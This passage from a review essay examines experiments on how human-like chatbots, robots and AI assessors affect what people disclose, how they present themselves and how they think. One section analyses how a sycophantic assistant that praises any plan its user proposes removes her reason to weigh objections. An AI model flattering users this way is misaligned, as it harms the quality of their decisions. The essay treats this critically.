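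Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003) criticised the politeness research for its tiny samples of students. They added pictures and voices to two web surveys and a telephone survey, each with more than a thousand people, and measured impression management with a questionnaire. Across the three surveys they found one significant effect, and it was very small. Surveys of that size would have detected modest effects, so their results are stronger evidence than the earlier laboratory results.

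Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) repeated the politeness experiment with a robot instead of a computer. At a military university in Munich, 107 students each chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a robot with a head and arms that gestures as it talks. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said it wanted to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. A hidden operator chose its lines. Students then rated Pepper and the conversation aloud, answering questions from Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet.

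Students did not give reliably kinder ratings when Pepper itself asked for them. On a five-point scale, they rated its likability at 3.05 when it asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. They rated the conversation at 4.16 when Pepper asked and 4.36 when the tablet did. All of these differences could be due to chance.

This result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one Nass and his co-authors reported, but not against a moderate one. Leichtmann and Nitsch designed their study to detect a medium-to-large effect, and calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect one of the size typical in social psychology. Their measures were also imperfect. Ratings of the conversation were already so high that politeness could hardly raise them. The likability scale, meant for rating people, included an item on whether the student would like Pepper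 as a coworker, and a future officer could like the robot and still answer no.

Pepper may also not have seemed enough like a person. Students felt more social presence, the sense of being with someone, when Pepper asked the questions than when the tablet did, but they did not reliably credit Pepper with more feelings or personality. The tablet also read its questions aloud, so the experiment tested the effect of a robot body but not of a voice.

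Other teams have had mixed results. In an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues with 63 people, participants rated a life-sized animated man as more competent when he asked about himself, but did not rate him higher on the three other scales. In a smartphone study by Carolus and colleagues with 108 people, participants rated a phone about the same whether they answered on that phone or on another one the researchers supplied, but they were harsher when they answered on their own phone. Carolus's team had predicted this, reasoning that people feel closer to their own phones and answer more honestly on them. If so, a familiar device may feel less like an observer than an unfamiliar one, however human either seems.

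### Chatbots that follow the conversation

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on human-like cues in text chatbots. Experiments that asked about something embarrassing are more informative about candor than a general average, because liking a chatbot and hiding one's drinking from it are both social responses but affect candor in opposite ways.

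The most informative study is *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, by Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018). They asked students how many drinks they had in a typical week and how often they had got drunk in the past 30 days, and for comparison, about exercise and eating fruit and vegetables. Some students answered questions from a 34-year-old man in professional dress, some filled in an online survey and the rest typed to a chatbot. The analysis covered 165 students, about 114 of whom used a chatbot.

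Some of the chatbots had an animated face, and some gave replies that fitted what the student had just written. If a student liked swimming, a chatbot with relevant replies would answer "Water sports are fun" and ask how often the student went. The others asked everyone the same follow-up questions, such as what else they enjoyed doing. After this small talk, all the chatbots asked the same questions about drinking and health.

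| Who or what asked | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Online survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Students reported less drinking when the chatbot's replies seemed to follow the conversation. Schuetzler and colleagues concluded that relevant replies make people more careful about the impression they make. Such replies made no reliable difference to answers about exercise or diet, which suggests that they affect only answers about things people would rather hide.

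The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The tests on the averages in the table were one-sided, and two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.04 for days drunk and 0.22 for drinks. Students also admitted drunkenness about as often to the relevant chatbot as in the online survey, and much more often to the generic one. Nobody knew how much the students really drank, so the relevant replies may have made them guarded, or the generic ones may have made them careless or boastful.

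The animated face had no significant effect. It was a loop that did not react to what the student typed, much like the recorded voice in the Zurich coin-flip study. The relevant replies seemed to matter less when the chatbot had a face, though that difference could be chance. Seeming to understand may do more than looking human to make a chatbot feel like an observer.

*Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* (Schick, Feine and colleagues, 2022) found that people gave almost identical answers on paper, on a web form and to a human-like chatbot. In the study, 146 young adults, mostly students, answered the same questions about distress and alcohol in all three formats. The chatbot had a human-like icon, could make small talk and paused as if typing. Social presence was higher with the chatbot (2.74 out of 7) than with the web form (1.48) or paper (1.79), but the three average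 alcohol scores were 3.43, 3.40 and 3.42. Telling half of the participants that the research team would immediately review their answers made no difference either.

Participants had only about a minute between versions, so they could remember and repeat their earlier answers. Schick and colleagues also found no differences in the first version each person completed, but that comparison had far less statistical power. Their chatbot also conversed poorly. It could return a greeting, but then it repeated its previous question. Its score of 2.74 out of 7 suggests that it hardly felt like company, so the experiment is a poor test of chatbots that do feel like company.

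Kang and Morie questioned 294 people online about breaking social norms, using either an animated character or a page of text. In some conditions the interviewer first admitted to breaking norms itself, for example by saying that it told lies when it had to. Preliminary results again showed no overall effect on impression management from either the character or the admissions. People who worry about their public image gave less flattering answers about themselves than people who worry less, but only when the character made these admissions. This was one of several comparisons, so the difference may well be due to chance.

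### Faces, voices and names

Studies that look at faces more directly have conflicting results. According to Schuetzler and colleagues, Lind and colleagues found that people gave more flattering answers to a survey with a face than to text alone. Schmidt-Catran and Hörstermann found that a picture made no difference. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) reports that Pickard and Roster (2020) found people more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated figure or a human interviewer.

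A face can also have the opposite effect. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023) describes an experiment by Stock, Schlögl and Groth with 178 people. Their chatbot appeared as a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain filled circle. When it asked people about their greatest fear, those who saw the woman gave longer and more detailed answers than the others.

Schlögl also reports that 15% of people (ten) skipped or dodged at least one question with the robot, compared with 12% (six) with the circle and 10% (six) with the woman. These counts are so small that they are weak evidence of a difference. The answers about fear are stronger evidence, although people usually expect sympathy for a fear, not blame.

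Voices and names on their own seem to matter little. The German market research institute NIM reports in *Do anthropomorphic chatbots influence our financial decision making* that giving a chatbot a voice had no effect. In an online experiment with 299 people, giving a chatbot a human-like, neutral or machine-like name did not significantly change how willing they were to disclose personal information, but they were more willing when the conversation had a practical purpose than when it was social.

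Effects may be weak partly because single cues do not make a chatbot seem human. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that nonverbal cues made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with human-like language or a human identity. A looping face on a chatbot that can't hold a conversation may seem odd instead of sociable. Most experiments add one cue at a time, so they may miss an effect that appears only when several cues fit together.

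### A chatbot introduced as a person

An experimenter can also leave the chatbot unchanged and tell people that it is human. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) had 22 adults each chat with two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Both asked about everyday personal topics such as health, work, social life and goals.

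People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, found Sam more comforting and thought Sam was more able to feel and act. But they rated D12 as friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it, so they were not more open with Sam on every measure.

Accounts differ on what the participants believed. The paper's abstract refers to "the false belief they were conversing with a human". *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) at one point describes Sam as the chatbot that people believed to be human, but also reports that most participants suspected both were chatbots. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that almost everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot and that the introduction alone caused the effect.

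If Laban is right, the result supports the "computers are social actors" theory. It would also affect how to read Gratch's experiment with a virtual interviewer, because the participants whom the team dropped for not believing the label might have responded to it anyway. But participants may have said more to Sam for a simpler reason. They all met both chatbots, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing and play along. With 22 people, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. And longer answers about work and goals do not show that people would admit something shameful.

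Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a much larger scale in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. In their study, 492 German students exchanged written answers to a series of questions with a partner, following a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers came either from real students or from Google's PaLM 2, an AI model that had invented six student characters. The researchers had collected all of these answers in advance, but participants thought the exchange was live.

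In the part of the study that compared labels, 334 people answered personal questions, for example about their most treasured memory. Some thought their partner was human and others thought it was an AI, and half of each group were right. Those who thought their partner was human felt closer to it afterwards (4.17 against 3.72 on a nine-point scale, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation) and wrote more (198 words on average against 182). Closeness grew during the exchange in both groups, so believing that the partner was an AI weakened the bond but did not prevent it.

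Self-disclosure, measured as the share of words that refer to oneself, emotions or other people, was about 34% under both labels. "I love my friends" would score high on this measure and "The money came out of the till" would score zero, so it is a weak measure of candor. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to weaker motivation to engage with an AI, but they did not measure whether people felt less judged by an AI.

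The AI's answers produced more closeness when people thought a person had written them. Among those who believed they had a human partner and answered the personal questions, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with real students' answers. The AI's answers contained more words about feelings and relationships (38% against 32%), and people whose partners used more of these words tended to use more themselves. The researchers suggest that the AI could open up without risk, while the students had reason to be careful. A human-like manner could increase disclosure partly because a partner that shares something personal invites the user to do the same. However, the AI's treasured memories were invented, and its advantage depended on deceiving people about who had written the answers.

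### People who value that an AI is not human

So far, the evidence for a human-like manner mostly concerns how much people write. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, argues that for the most private subjects it helps if an AI does not seem human. He analysed a 2025 survey of 2,400 generative AI users in Japan, which an advertising group had commissioned for other purposes. He counted respondents as perceiving the AI as non-human if they said they used it partly because "the partner is not human", so that they need not worry about what it thinks. He also identified respondents who felt that the AI's logic or way of thinking resembled their own. The main outcome was whether respondents had consulted an AI about something they could not tell others.

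| What people reported | People | Had consulted AI about something they could not tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| AI thinks like me | 262 | 16.8% |
| No worry, because AI is not human | 91 | 40.7% |
| Both | 61 | 52.5% |

Shibuya describes the gap between the first and last rows as an eleven-fold increase in the likelihood of disclosure, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of people who confided was about six times as high. The odds ratio of 11.35 has a wide margin of error (6.7 to 19.2) because only 61 people reported both perceptions.

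This was a cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, so it cannot show whether people confide in an AI because it is not human or confide for some other reason and later explain it that way. Shibuya acknowledges a similar problem with users' feeling that the AI thinks like them. A third factor could also produce the pattern. Heavy users have had more chances both to confide and to notice advantages, and some respondents tick more boxes than others.

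Part of the connection also comes from overlap between the questions, since someone who says they use AI because they need not worry about its opinion has probably discussed something they would otherwise worry about. Most of the people in the survey who had told an AI something they could not tell others (220 of 289) had not chosen this reason.

Shibuya also measured how deeply people disclosed by adding up four survey answers, but two of these were about trust and feeling secure rather than disclosure. Participants were not asked how human-like the AI seemed. A user can find an assistant warm and person-like without expecting it to judge. To test whether seeming non-human causes candor, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more and less human-like versions of the same assistant.

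### Rapport and judgment

Human-like cues can make someone feel comfortable and connected, which is called rapport, and they can also make her expect to be judged. NIM reports signs of both in its own experiments: a chatbot's social presence increased trust, but it had a negative effect if users felt observed. A simplified formula shows how the same cue could then help in one conversation and hurt in another. The cue increases candor when

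ΔR > b × ΔJ

Here ΔR is the rapport the cue adds, ΔJ is the judgment it leads the user to expect, and b is how bad the answer would make her look. In an invented example, a human name and photo add 2 to rapport and 1 to expected judgment. If an assistant asks the woman with the card debt what she fears most, b might be 0.5. The rapport then outweighs the judgment, so she writes more. If it asks where the money went, b might be 3, and she tells it less than she would tell a plain text box.

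This fits many of the results. Rapport seems to outweigh concern about judgment when the subject is personal but not discreditable, such as a fear, a treasured memory or one's goals. The reverse seems true when an honest answer would look bad, as with students' drinking or the shame in Pickard and Roster's interviews. Whether the user expects blame therefore matters more than how intimate the subject is.

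People also differ in how much they mind blame. In *Beyond Words*, Richardson and Schuetzler asked people to respond to imagined chatbot conversations. Relevant chatbot replies generally increased people's stated willingness to disclose, but not among those who tend to give socially desirable answers or who were highly sensitive. These people have a higher b in the formula.

The formula does not explain why human-like cues made no overall difference to answers about drinking and lying, both discreditable, in the experiments by Schick and by Kang and Morie. Their cues may have been too weak to add much rapport or sense of being judged, but that is an easy explanation to give after a null result.

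A more serious problem is that the studies in which human-like cues seem to build rapport mostly measured how much people wrote, while those in which the cues seem to make people feel judged measured what they admitted. People may write longer answers to something that seems like a person because a short answer feels rude, without being any more candid. To separate politeness from candor, an experiment would need to ask about both harmless and discreditable subjects, with and without the cues, and count both words and admissions.

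### From scripted chatbots to current assistants

Most of these experiments used chatbots that could do very little. Schuetzler's chatbot matched students' answers to a prepared list of replies, Schick's could not discuss anything beyond its questions, and Sam and D12 followed a script. Even Kleinert's AI partner never responded to anything the participants wrote. Current assistants give relevant replies to nearly everything a person writes, including embarrassing details.

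If relevant replies made Schuetzler's students more guarded, then a plain text assistant with no name or face already has the strongest of these cues. Adding a name or photo might then change little, because the user already feels understood. But a current assistant can also respond kindly to a confession, which Schuetzler's chatbot did not do, and users who have seen this many times may expect less judgment than the students did. Evidence from 2018 cannot show which effect is stronger.

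A chatbot's memory may matter as much as its manner. Cox suggests that people may feel more judged by a chatbot that precisely recalls what they told it earlier. In one of his studies, the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, and a user who did not feel judged said talking to it was like "journaling with helpful prompts".

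## Thinking, and seeming to think, in front of an audience

Researchers can count coin tosses and confessions, but they have to measure deliberation indirectly. They time people as they solve problems, score the reasons people write down, or ask people how they think. People can easily fake answers about their own thinking. The woman with the card debt could assure a lender that she had gone through the figures carefully without having considered any more reasons than before. An observer might therefore make her think harder, think worse, or only want to look thoughtful.

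### Easy tasks, hard tasks and other people

In 1898 the psychologist Norman Triplett, who had noticed that cyclists rode faster in company, had children wind fishing reels alone and against another child. *Social Facilitation*, by Vaughan, Grady and colleagues, reports that a 2005 reanalysis found a marginal difference at best in Triplett's data, but that more than 400 children in a preregistered 2025 replication wound faster together than alone. The other child was a rival, so competition could explain this as well as observation could.

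The presence of others can also impair performance. In another early experiment, people who learned nonsense syllables in front of others needed more attempts and made more errors. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed an explanation for both kinds of result, which Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016) describe in a handbook chapter also called *Social Facilitation*. He suggested that the presence of others arouses people, and that arousal strengthens the dominant response, the one that comes most readily. That response is usually right on an easy or well-practised task, so having others present helps, but it is usually wrong on a difficult or unfamiliar one, so having them there hurts. With an audience, someone adding seven and five will say "twelve" a little faster. Someone deciding whether to move a debt to a loan with a lower rate may also say "yes" faster, although a lower rate over a longer period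 can cost more in total. Psychologists use the term social facilitation for both the improvement and the impairment.

Zajonc tested his idea on cockroaches, which ran a straight course faster and a maze more slowly when other cockroaches were there. In a 2020 replication, cockroaches ran both more slowly when others were there.

Zajonc thought that the mere presence of others was enough to arouse people. Nickolas Cottrell argued that an audience arouses people because they have learned to expect praise or blame from it, a response known as evaluation apprehension. Robert Baron and others argued that an audience competes with the task for attention, and that people under this strain attend to fewer things. Narrower attention helps if a task depends on one or two cues and hurts if it depends on many.

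The arousal and attention accounts predict different results on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green. Reading the word is the dominant response and gives the wrong answer, so Zajonc's arousal account predicts that an audience will make people slower. Pascal Huguet and colleagues (1999) found instead that the words interfered less when an audience was watching or sat out of sight, though not when the audience paid no attention. Narrower attention would explain this, because people need to attend only to the ink. Critics replied that odd instructions had slowed the people who worked alone. Huguet and other colleagues later removed those instructions and still found the effect in some conditions, but their participants had reason to think that the experimenter would see their scores. Seitchik and colleagues conclude that psychologists are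 no closer to isolating the cause than they were a century ago.

Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others made people faster on simple tasks, but slower and less accurate on complex ones. It improved accuracy on simple tasks only slightly, and a modest number of unpublished null results could cancel that gain. All the effects were small, with presence explaining between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in a typical experiment (a Cohen's d of roughly 0.1 to 0.35). Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, note that 160 unpublished null results would also be enough to cancel the slowing on complex tasks, fewer than the usual rule-of-thumb threshold of 280.

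Bond and Titus also found that the effects were unrelated to how much people feared evaluation, which seems to count against Cottrell's explanation. But in 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter stayed in the room during the "alone" condition, and in 52 of those the participant could see the experimenter. Even a participant in an empty room knows that somebody will look at the results. Most of these experiments therefore compared two degrees of observation, which could shrink the measured effect and make its cause harder to identify.

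If evaluation apprehension causes audience effects, an assistant will affect a user's thinking only if the user believes it can form an opinion of them. If distraction causes them, an assistant that moves, speaks or seems likely to interrupt could impair difficult thinking even in someone who does not regard it as an observer.

### Virtual humans and robots as onlookers

Park and Catrambone (2007), in *Social Facilitation Effects of Virtual Humans*, had 108 students solve easy and hard anagrams, mazes and arithmetic puzzles. Each student worked partly alone, partly beside a human observer, and partly beside a monitor showing an animated human head that blinked and breathed. The researchers described the head as an artificial intelligence that was checking the tasks for mistakes, not studying how the student worked.

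On all three kinds of task, students solved easy problems faster and hard problems more slowly with the head beside them than alone. A human observer had the same effects, and they were stronger than the head's on easy anagrams, easy mazes and hard arithmetic. The slowing on hard mazes would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test, but the overall pattern was strong. It fits poorly with Blascovich's threshold model, in which a known program needs near-perfect realism to influence what people consciously do. Perhaps solving an anagram with something beside you is closer to a reflex than to a conscious act, or perhaps the head was simply distracting. Park and Catrambone did not test for distraction with a moving object that nobody would take for company.

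Miller, Jun and colleagues (2019), in *Social interaction in augmented reality*, found the same pattern in 60 people whose headsets made a virtual person appear in the real room. They also note that earlier experiments with virtual audiences had consistently found that people did worse on hard tasks and no better on easy ones.

In *Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality*, Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2023) had about a hundred people wear virtual-reality headsets and judge whether pairs of shapes and patterns matched. Some had a human-like figure in the virtual room, some had a video camera on a tripod, and the rest had, as a control, an office fan that turned in the same way. On the difficult problems, people were right 81% of the time with the figure, 91% with the camera and 88% with the fan, so movement alone did not explain the lower accuracy with the figure. No group improved on the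 easy problems.

The experiment also led half of the participants to believe that any monitoring came from a human researcher and half that it came from an AI. A message on the virtual screen announced when monitoring began and ended. Monitoring slowed answers by 54 milliseconds in the human group and 32 in the AI group. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in the human group and 0.3 in the AI group, and only the human group's drop was significant. Sutskova and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond more to a watcher with a mind. However, they had predicted an interaction between the kind of watcher, monitoring and problem difficulty, and it was far from significant. The slowdowns differed by only 22 milliseconds on answers that took nearly two seconds, which is weak evidence that people ignore an AI's attention.

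Robots have had similar effects. Riether, Hegel and colleagues (2012), in *Social facilitation with social robots?*, compared 106 people doing easy and complex tasks alone, with a human present or with a robot present, and reported the predicted effects. According to Irfan and colleagues, the robot and the human affected performance about equally, but participants felt more observed by the robot. They may have suspected that somebody was watching through its eyes. The robot's noise or movement may also have distracted them, as a Université Clermont Auvergne (2025) project description points out. In an older experiment, a mannequin, which neither moves nor makes noise, had no effect.

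Nicolas Spatola and colleagues (2018) had people take the Stroop test in the presence of a humanoid robot that had earlier talked to them in either a friendly or a contemptuous way. The contemptuous robot improved their performance. People may feel more observed by a machine that seems to dislike them, or they may just pay closer attention to anything threatening.

Irfan and colleagues planned to compare two robots as onlookers, but first tested whether a human onlooker had an effect. They found none. In one study, 45 students matched coloured shapes and answered questions about a story, either alone or with somebody sitting in the room. In another, 31 people added numbers for 20p per correct sum on a laptop that displayed each answer in advance, supposedly because of a fault. Participants appeared to cheat on 24% of the sums with an observer at the table and 22% without one. The team never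 ran the robot conditions.

These groups were far too small to settle the matter. The study of 45 students had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.85 or larger, more than twice the largest that Bond and Titus reported. Nearly everyone also matched the shapes almost perfectly, leaving little room for improvement. The more informative result was that people who did the sums alone felt *more* observed than those with somebody at the table (2.69 against 1.75 on a five-point scale). An onlooker who is visibly just sitting there may worry people less than an unseen researcher, and an assistant with a face may likewise worry them less than whoever might read the chat.

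### Having to give reasons

Unlike someone being watched by a silent onlooker, a user who describes a decision to an assistant may expect a reply, a question or an objection. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it in 1999 and concluded that it improves thinking only under particular conditions. It prompts self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience seems well informed, cares about accuracy, asks about the reasoning more than the outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

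In experiments in the 1980s, Tetlock asked people for their views on controversial issues and told some of them that they would have to justify those views to another person. Those who knew the person was liberal or conservative shifted their views towards that person's. Those who did not know the person's views considered more sides of the issue. In a later experiment, people who stated their position before listing their thoughts tended to stick to it and defend it.

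A simple model shows why the audience's views matter so much. It pays to think through a possible objection in advance if

p × L > e

where p is the chance that the audience will raise the objection, L is how much the person would mind having no answer, and e is the effort of finding one.

The woman with the debt is wondering whether to pay off her cards with her emergency savings. If she keeps the savings, an adviser might object that the cards charge far more interest than the savings earn. If she spends them, the adviser might object that she could not pay for car repairs. Suppose e is 1 and L is 4 for both objections. If she has no idea what the adviser thinks, p might be 0.5 for each, so each is worth 2 and she works through both. If she knows that the adviser always wants debts paid first, p might be 0.9 for the first objection and 0.1 for the second. The second is then worth only 0.4,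 so she has no reason to think about car repairs, and she can escape the first by agreeing to pay off the cards. If she has already moved the money, working through the objections cannot change the decision, and she will probably put her effort into defending it.

A sycophantic assistant, one that readily agrees with its users, lowers p for every objection. If she expects it to praise either plan, both objections might have a p of 0.1 and be worth only 0.4, so she prepares for neither. This failure differs from drifting towards the assistant's opinion, and warning her about the assistant's bias would not fix it, because the assistant favours whatever she says.

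Many users also learn the assistant's view before forming their own. They ask "Should I pay off the cards?", read the answer and then start thinking, by which point they know their audience's views. A user would avoid this by asking for objections to both plans or by writing down her own reasons first, though she might then feel committed to those reasons.

We still need to know how large L is when the audience is a machine. In the experiment by So and his co-authors, people justified an embarrassing problem to an AI adviser half as often as to a human one, so many users may not feel that they owe an assistant reasons. If L is 1, she has no reason to prepare even for an assistant whose views she cannot guess, because 0.5 × 1 is less than 1. But L should rise sharply when the machine decides something that matters, such as who gets a job. Everything in this example is a prediction, because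 Tetlock's participants expected to answer to people.

### What people show an AI assessor

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants to test how people present themselves when an AI is assessing them. They proposed that people see AI as logical and unfeeling, assume it values those qualities in others, and so describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than they would to a human assessor. The table gives the results for AI and human assessors in the main studies.

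| Study | People | Measure | AI | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | Freelancers applying for a real job: intuitive (1) to analytical (7) | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
| 1 | 513 | Imagined college application: analytical approach (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| | | Same application: intuitive approach (1–7) | 4.20 | 4.82 | d = −0.43 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Imagined job application: thinking (1) to feeling (7) | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = −0.30 |
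| 3 | 1,138 | Analytical approach (1–7), first session | 5.85 | 5.60 | d = 0.26 |
| 4 | 1,789 | Ranking of own qualities (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |
| 5a | 2,321 | Same ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.10 |
| 5b | 2,370 | Same ranking | 19 | 20 | r = 0.06 |
| 6 | 2,330 | Same ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.15 |

The effect is small to moderate and always in the same direction. All the studies were preregistered, and most were large enough to detect effects of this size. The ranking studies matter most because their participants had something to gain. People who wanted to join a paid research pool ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The score is the sum of the four analytical qualities' positions, so it ranges from 10 to 26, and 18 means no preference. The effects in these studies, with r between 0.06 and 0.15 (d between about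 0.12 and 0.30), were somewhat smaller than in the imagined applications.

The studies also give good evidence that beliefs about what the AI favours cause this difference in self-presentation. In Study 1, people believed much more strongly that the AI favoured analytical qualities than that the human did (5.79 against 4.19, d = 1.23). In Study 5a, participants who first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong then ranked themselves much as people did for a human. In Study 5b, those who wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people did for a human. Study 6 described a procedure in which an AI made the early selection and a human made the final decision, and the results fell between those for an AI and those for a human.

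This is Tetlock's drift towards a known audience, except that people were guessing at the audience's views. It also complicates the findings on advice and confession, where people seemed to manage their image less with machines. In Study 3, people who described themselves without being assessed had an average analytical score of 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those facing a human assessor and 5.85 for those facing an AI. On this measure, the AI assessor had more than twice the effect of the human one (d = 0.45 against 0.19). Human assessors may prompt people to exaggerate other qualities, such as warmth, which this comparison would miss. But people do slant what they say to a machine if they think they know what it rewards and the reward matters to them. Treiman's participants, who rejected unfair offers to train an AI, were also acting on a belief about what the machine would do with their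 answers.

Goergen and colleagues estimated that if an employer wanted people who scored above 6 out of 7 for an analytical approach, 27% of all participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. This is a share of everyone who took part, not of the people hired, and it is not the increase in the number selected. The estimate requires two answers from each person, so it presumably comes from the 390 people who faced one kind of assessor and, at least four days later, the other. On average they rated themselves 0.48 points higher for the AI, but the effect size of 0.41 implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of people rated themselves as less analytical for the AI. Some people must therefore have qualified only under the human, and the 27% overstates the net change because it does not subtract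 them. The effect would also show most at a cut-off of 6, because the average score for the AI was 6.00, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

Participants in these studies said how they would approach a task or which qualities described them, but they did not have to solve a problem, so the results measure how analytical people want to seem. If anything, the additional questions in Study 3 suggest that people can seem analytical without thinking hard, because those facing the AI described themselves as putting in less effort. They also claimed less creativity, less willingness to take risks and less attention to ethical and social considerations. These questions were exploratory, but effort and ethical reflection are a large part of what most people mean by good deliberation.

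The link may be weaker among real applicants. Goergen's team surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. Those who more strongly suspected that it used an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

### Work for a machine judge

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Half were told that a graduate student would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate their captions were, and half that ChatGPT would. Every caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. People competed only against others with the same judge, so it made no difference whether they thought ChatGPT was lenient.

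People wrote longer captions for ChatGPT (251 characters on average against 229) and finished them sooner (85 seconds against 94), so they produced text about a fifth faster. Among captions of the same length, those for ChatGPT were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether doctoral students or an AI model graded them. Almog and colleagues control for length because the judge affected it, but this makes the result harder to interpret. The extra length may have made up for some of the lost quality, so the captions for ChatGPT were not necessarily worse overall.

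The writers may have cared less about ChatGPT's opinion, or they may have guessed that it favors long answers, much as Goergen's participants guessed that it favors analytical people. The first explanation concerns social image and the second strategy. Asking the writers what they thought ChatGPT rewarded, as Goergen's team did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Half-formed ideas

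A caption is finished when the judge sees it, but deliberation often starts with a guess or a plan that may turn out to be silly, and an audience could do more damage at that stage. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that people who brainstormed alone came up with fewer ideas when they expected somebody to evaluate them. Brainstorming groups, however, do badly mostly because members have to wait while others talk, not because they fear evaluation, and that wait is not a problem with an assistant.

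According to *The effects of an unfamiliar experimenter on proactive and reactive control*, Floyd Allport observed in the 1920s that people who worked on a reasoning task in a group produced more arguments than people who worked alone, but less thoughtful ones. The others in Allport's groups were working too, so this is not strictly an audience effect, but it is a reason not to judge the quality of thinking by the quantity of text.

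People who chatted with a machine in Croes's experiment feared its judgment less than a human's, so they might share rougher ideas with it, and sooner. They might also drop a bad idea more easily, since nobody will remember that they once defended it. But Goergen's participants claimed to be less creative and less willing to take risks in front of an AI. The most likely reason for the difference is that Goergen's AI decided who got in, while Croes's chatbot was only there to talk to. A single assistant can have both roles, for example when a student tries out an essay plan on a program that the school also uses for grading.

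Comparing the ideas people bring to an AI with those they bring to a person is hard because the listener's replies can shape the ideas. A good assistant can turn a vague remark into a finished plan within seconds, so if people seem bolder or more inventive with the AI, the assistant's contributions could be the reason. An experimenter could avoid this by collecting the first version of each idea before any reply, or by having the person and the AI give identical replies.

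### Watching the work and doing the work

Research on AI and critical thinking has the same problem. For example, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and found the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users had handed over some of the writing, but they had also typed their thoughts to something that might have seemed to judge them, and they had an extra window competing for their attention. Any of these could change how someone thinks, though handing over the work probably has by far the largest effect.

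Separating observation from help takes four groups.

| | Assistant only reads | Assistant also helps |
|---|---|---|
| User believes it judges or remembers | Observation | Observation and help |
| User believes it does neither | Neither | Help |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of observation, while comparing the columns gives the effect of help. Studies like Kosmyna's compare a group from the right-hand column with people who have no assistant, so their results don't show how much of the difference is due to observation. Park and Catrambone's animated head and Sutskova's monitoring AI belong in the left-hand column because neither offered help.

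People accept different amounts of help depending on who is watching, which even this design doesn't account for. In the captioning experiment, about 10% of captions for the human judge and 20% of those for ChatGPT appeared to involve outside tools, which Almog and colleagues detected mainly from pasted text. They also paid people to say truthfully whether they had used a program like ChatGPT, and the answers showed the same pattern. In Almog's earlier experiment on image concerns, people ignored useful AI advice because of how taking it would look. A human observer can therefore make people do more of their own thinking simply because they would be embarrassed to hand it over. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of observation has to fix how much the assistant does, or at least measure it.

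Outside help does not explain the captioning results, since captions that people wrote with tools tended to be better. The remaining difference is in the writers' own work and depended on who was judging, which is as close as this experiment comes to showing an effect of the observer alone. However, it compared a machine judge with a human one, not an assistant that judges with one that doesn't. Almog's setup could be adapted to compare those two kinds of assistant. ChatGPT judged each caption separately, with no record of earlier ones. Half the writers could be told this and the other half told that the judge would remember their earlier captions, so the two groups would differ only in what they believed about its memory.

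## Who else may read the conversation, and private reasoning

A researcher can tell writers what a judge will remember about their work, but users of a commercial assistant have to work out who might read what they type. Some hold back because they imagine readers who will never look, while others write as if nobody else could see chats that lawyers later quote in court.

### The path of one message

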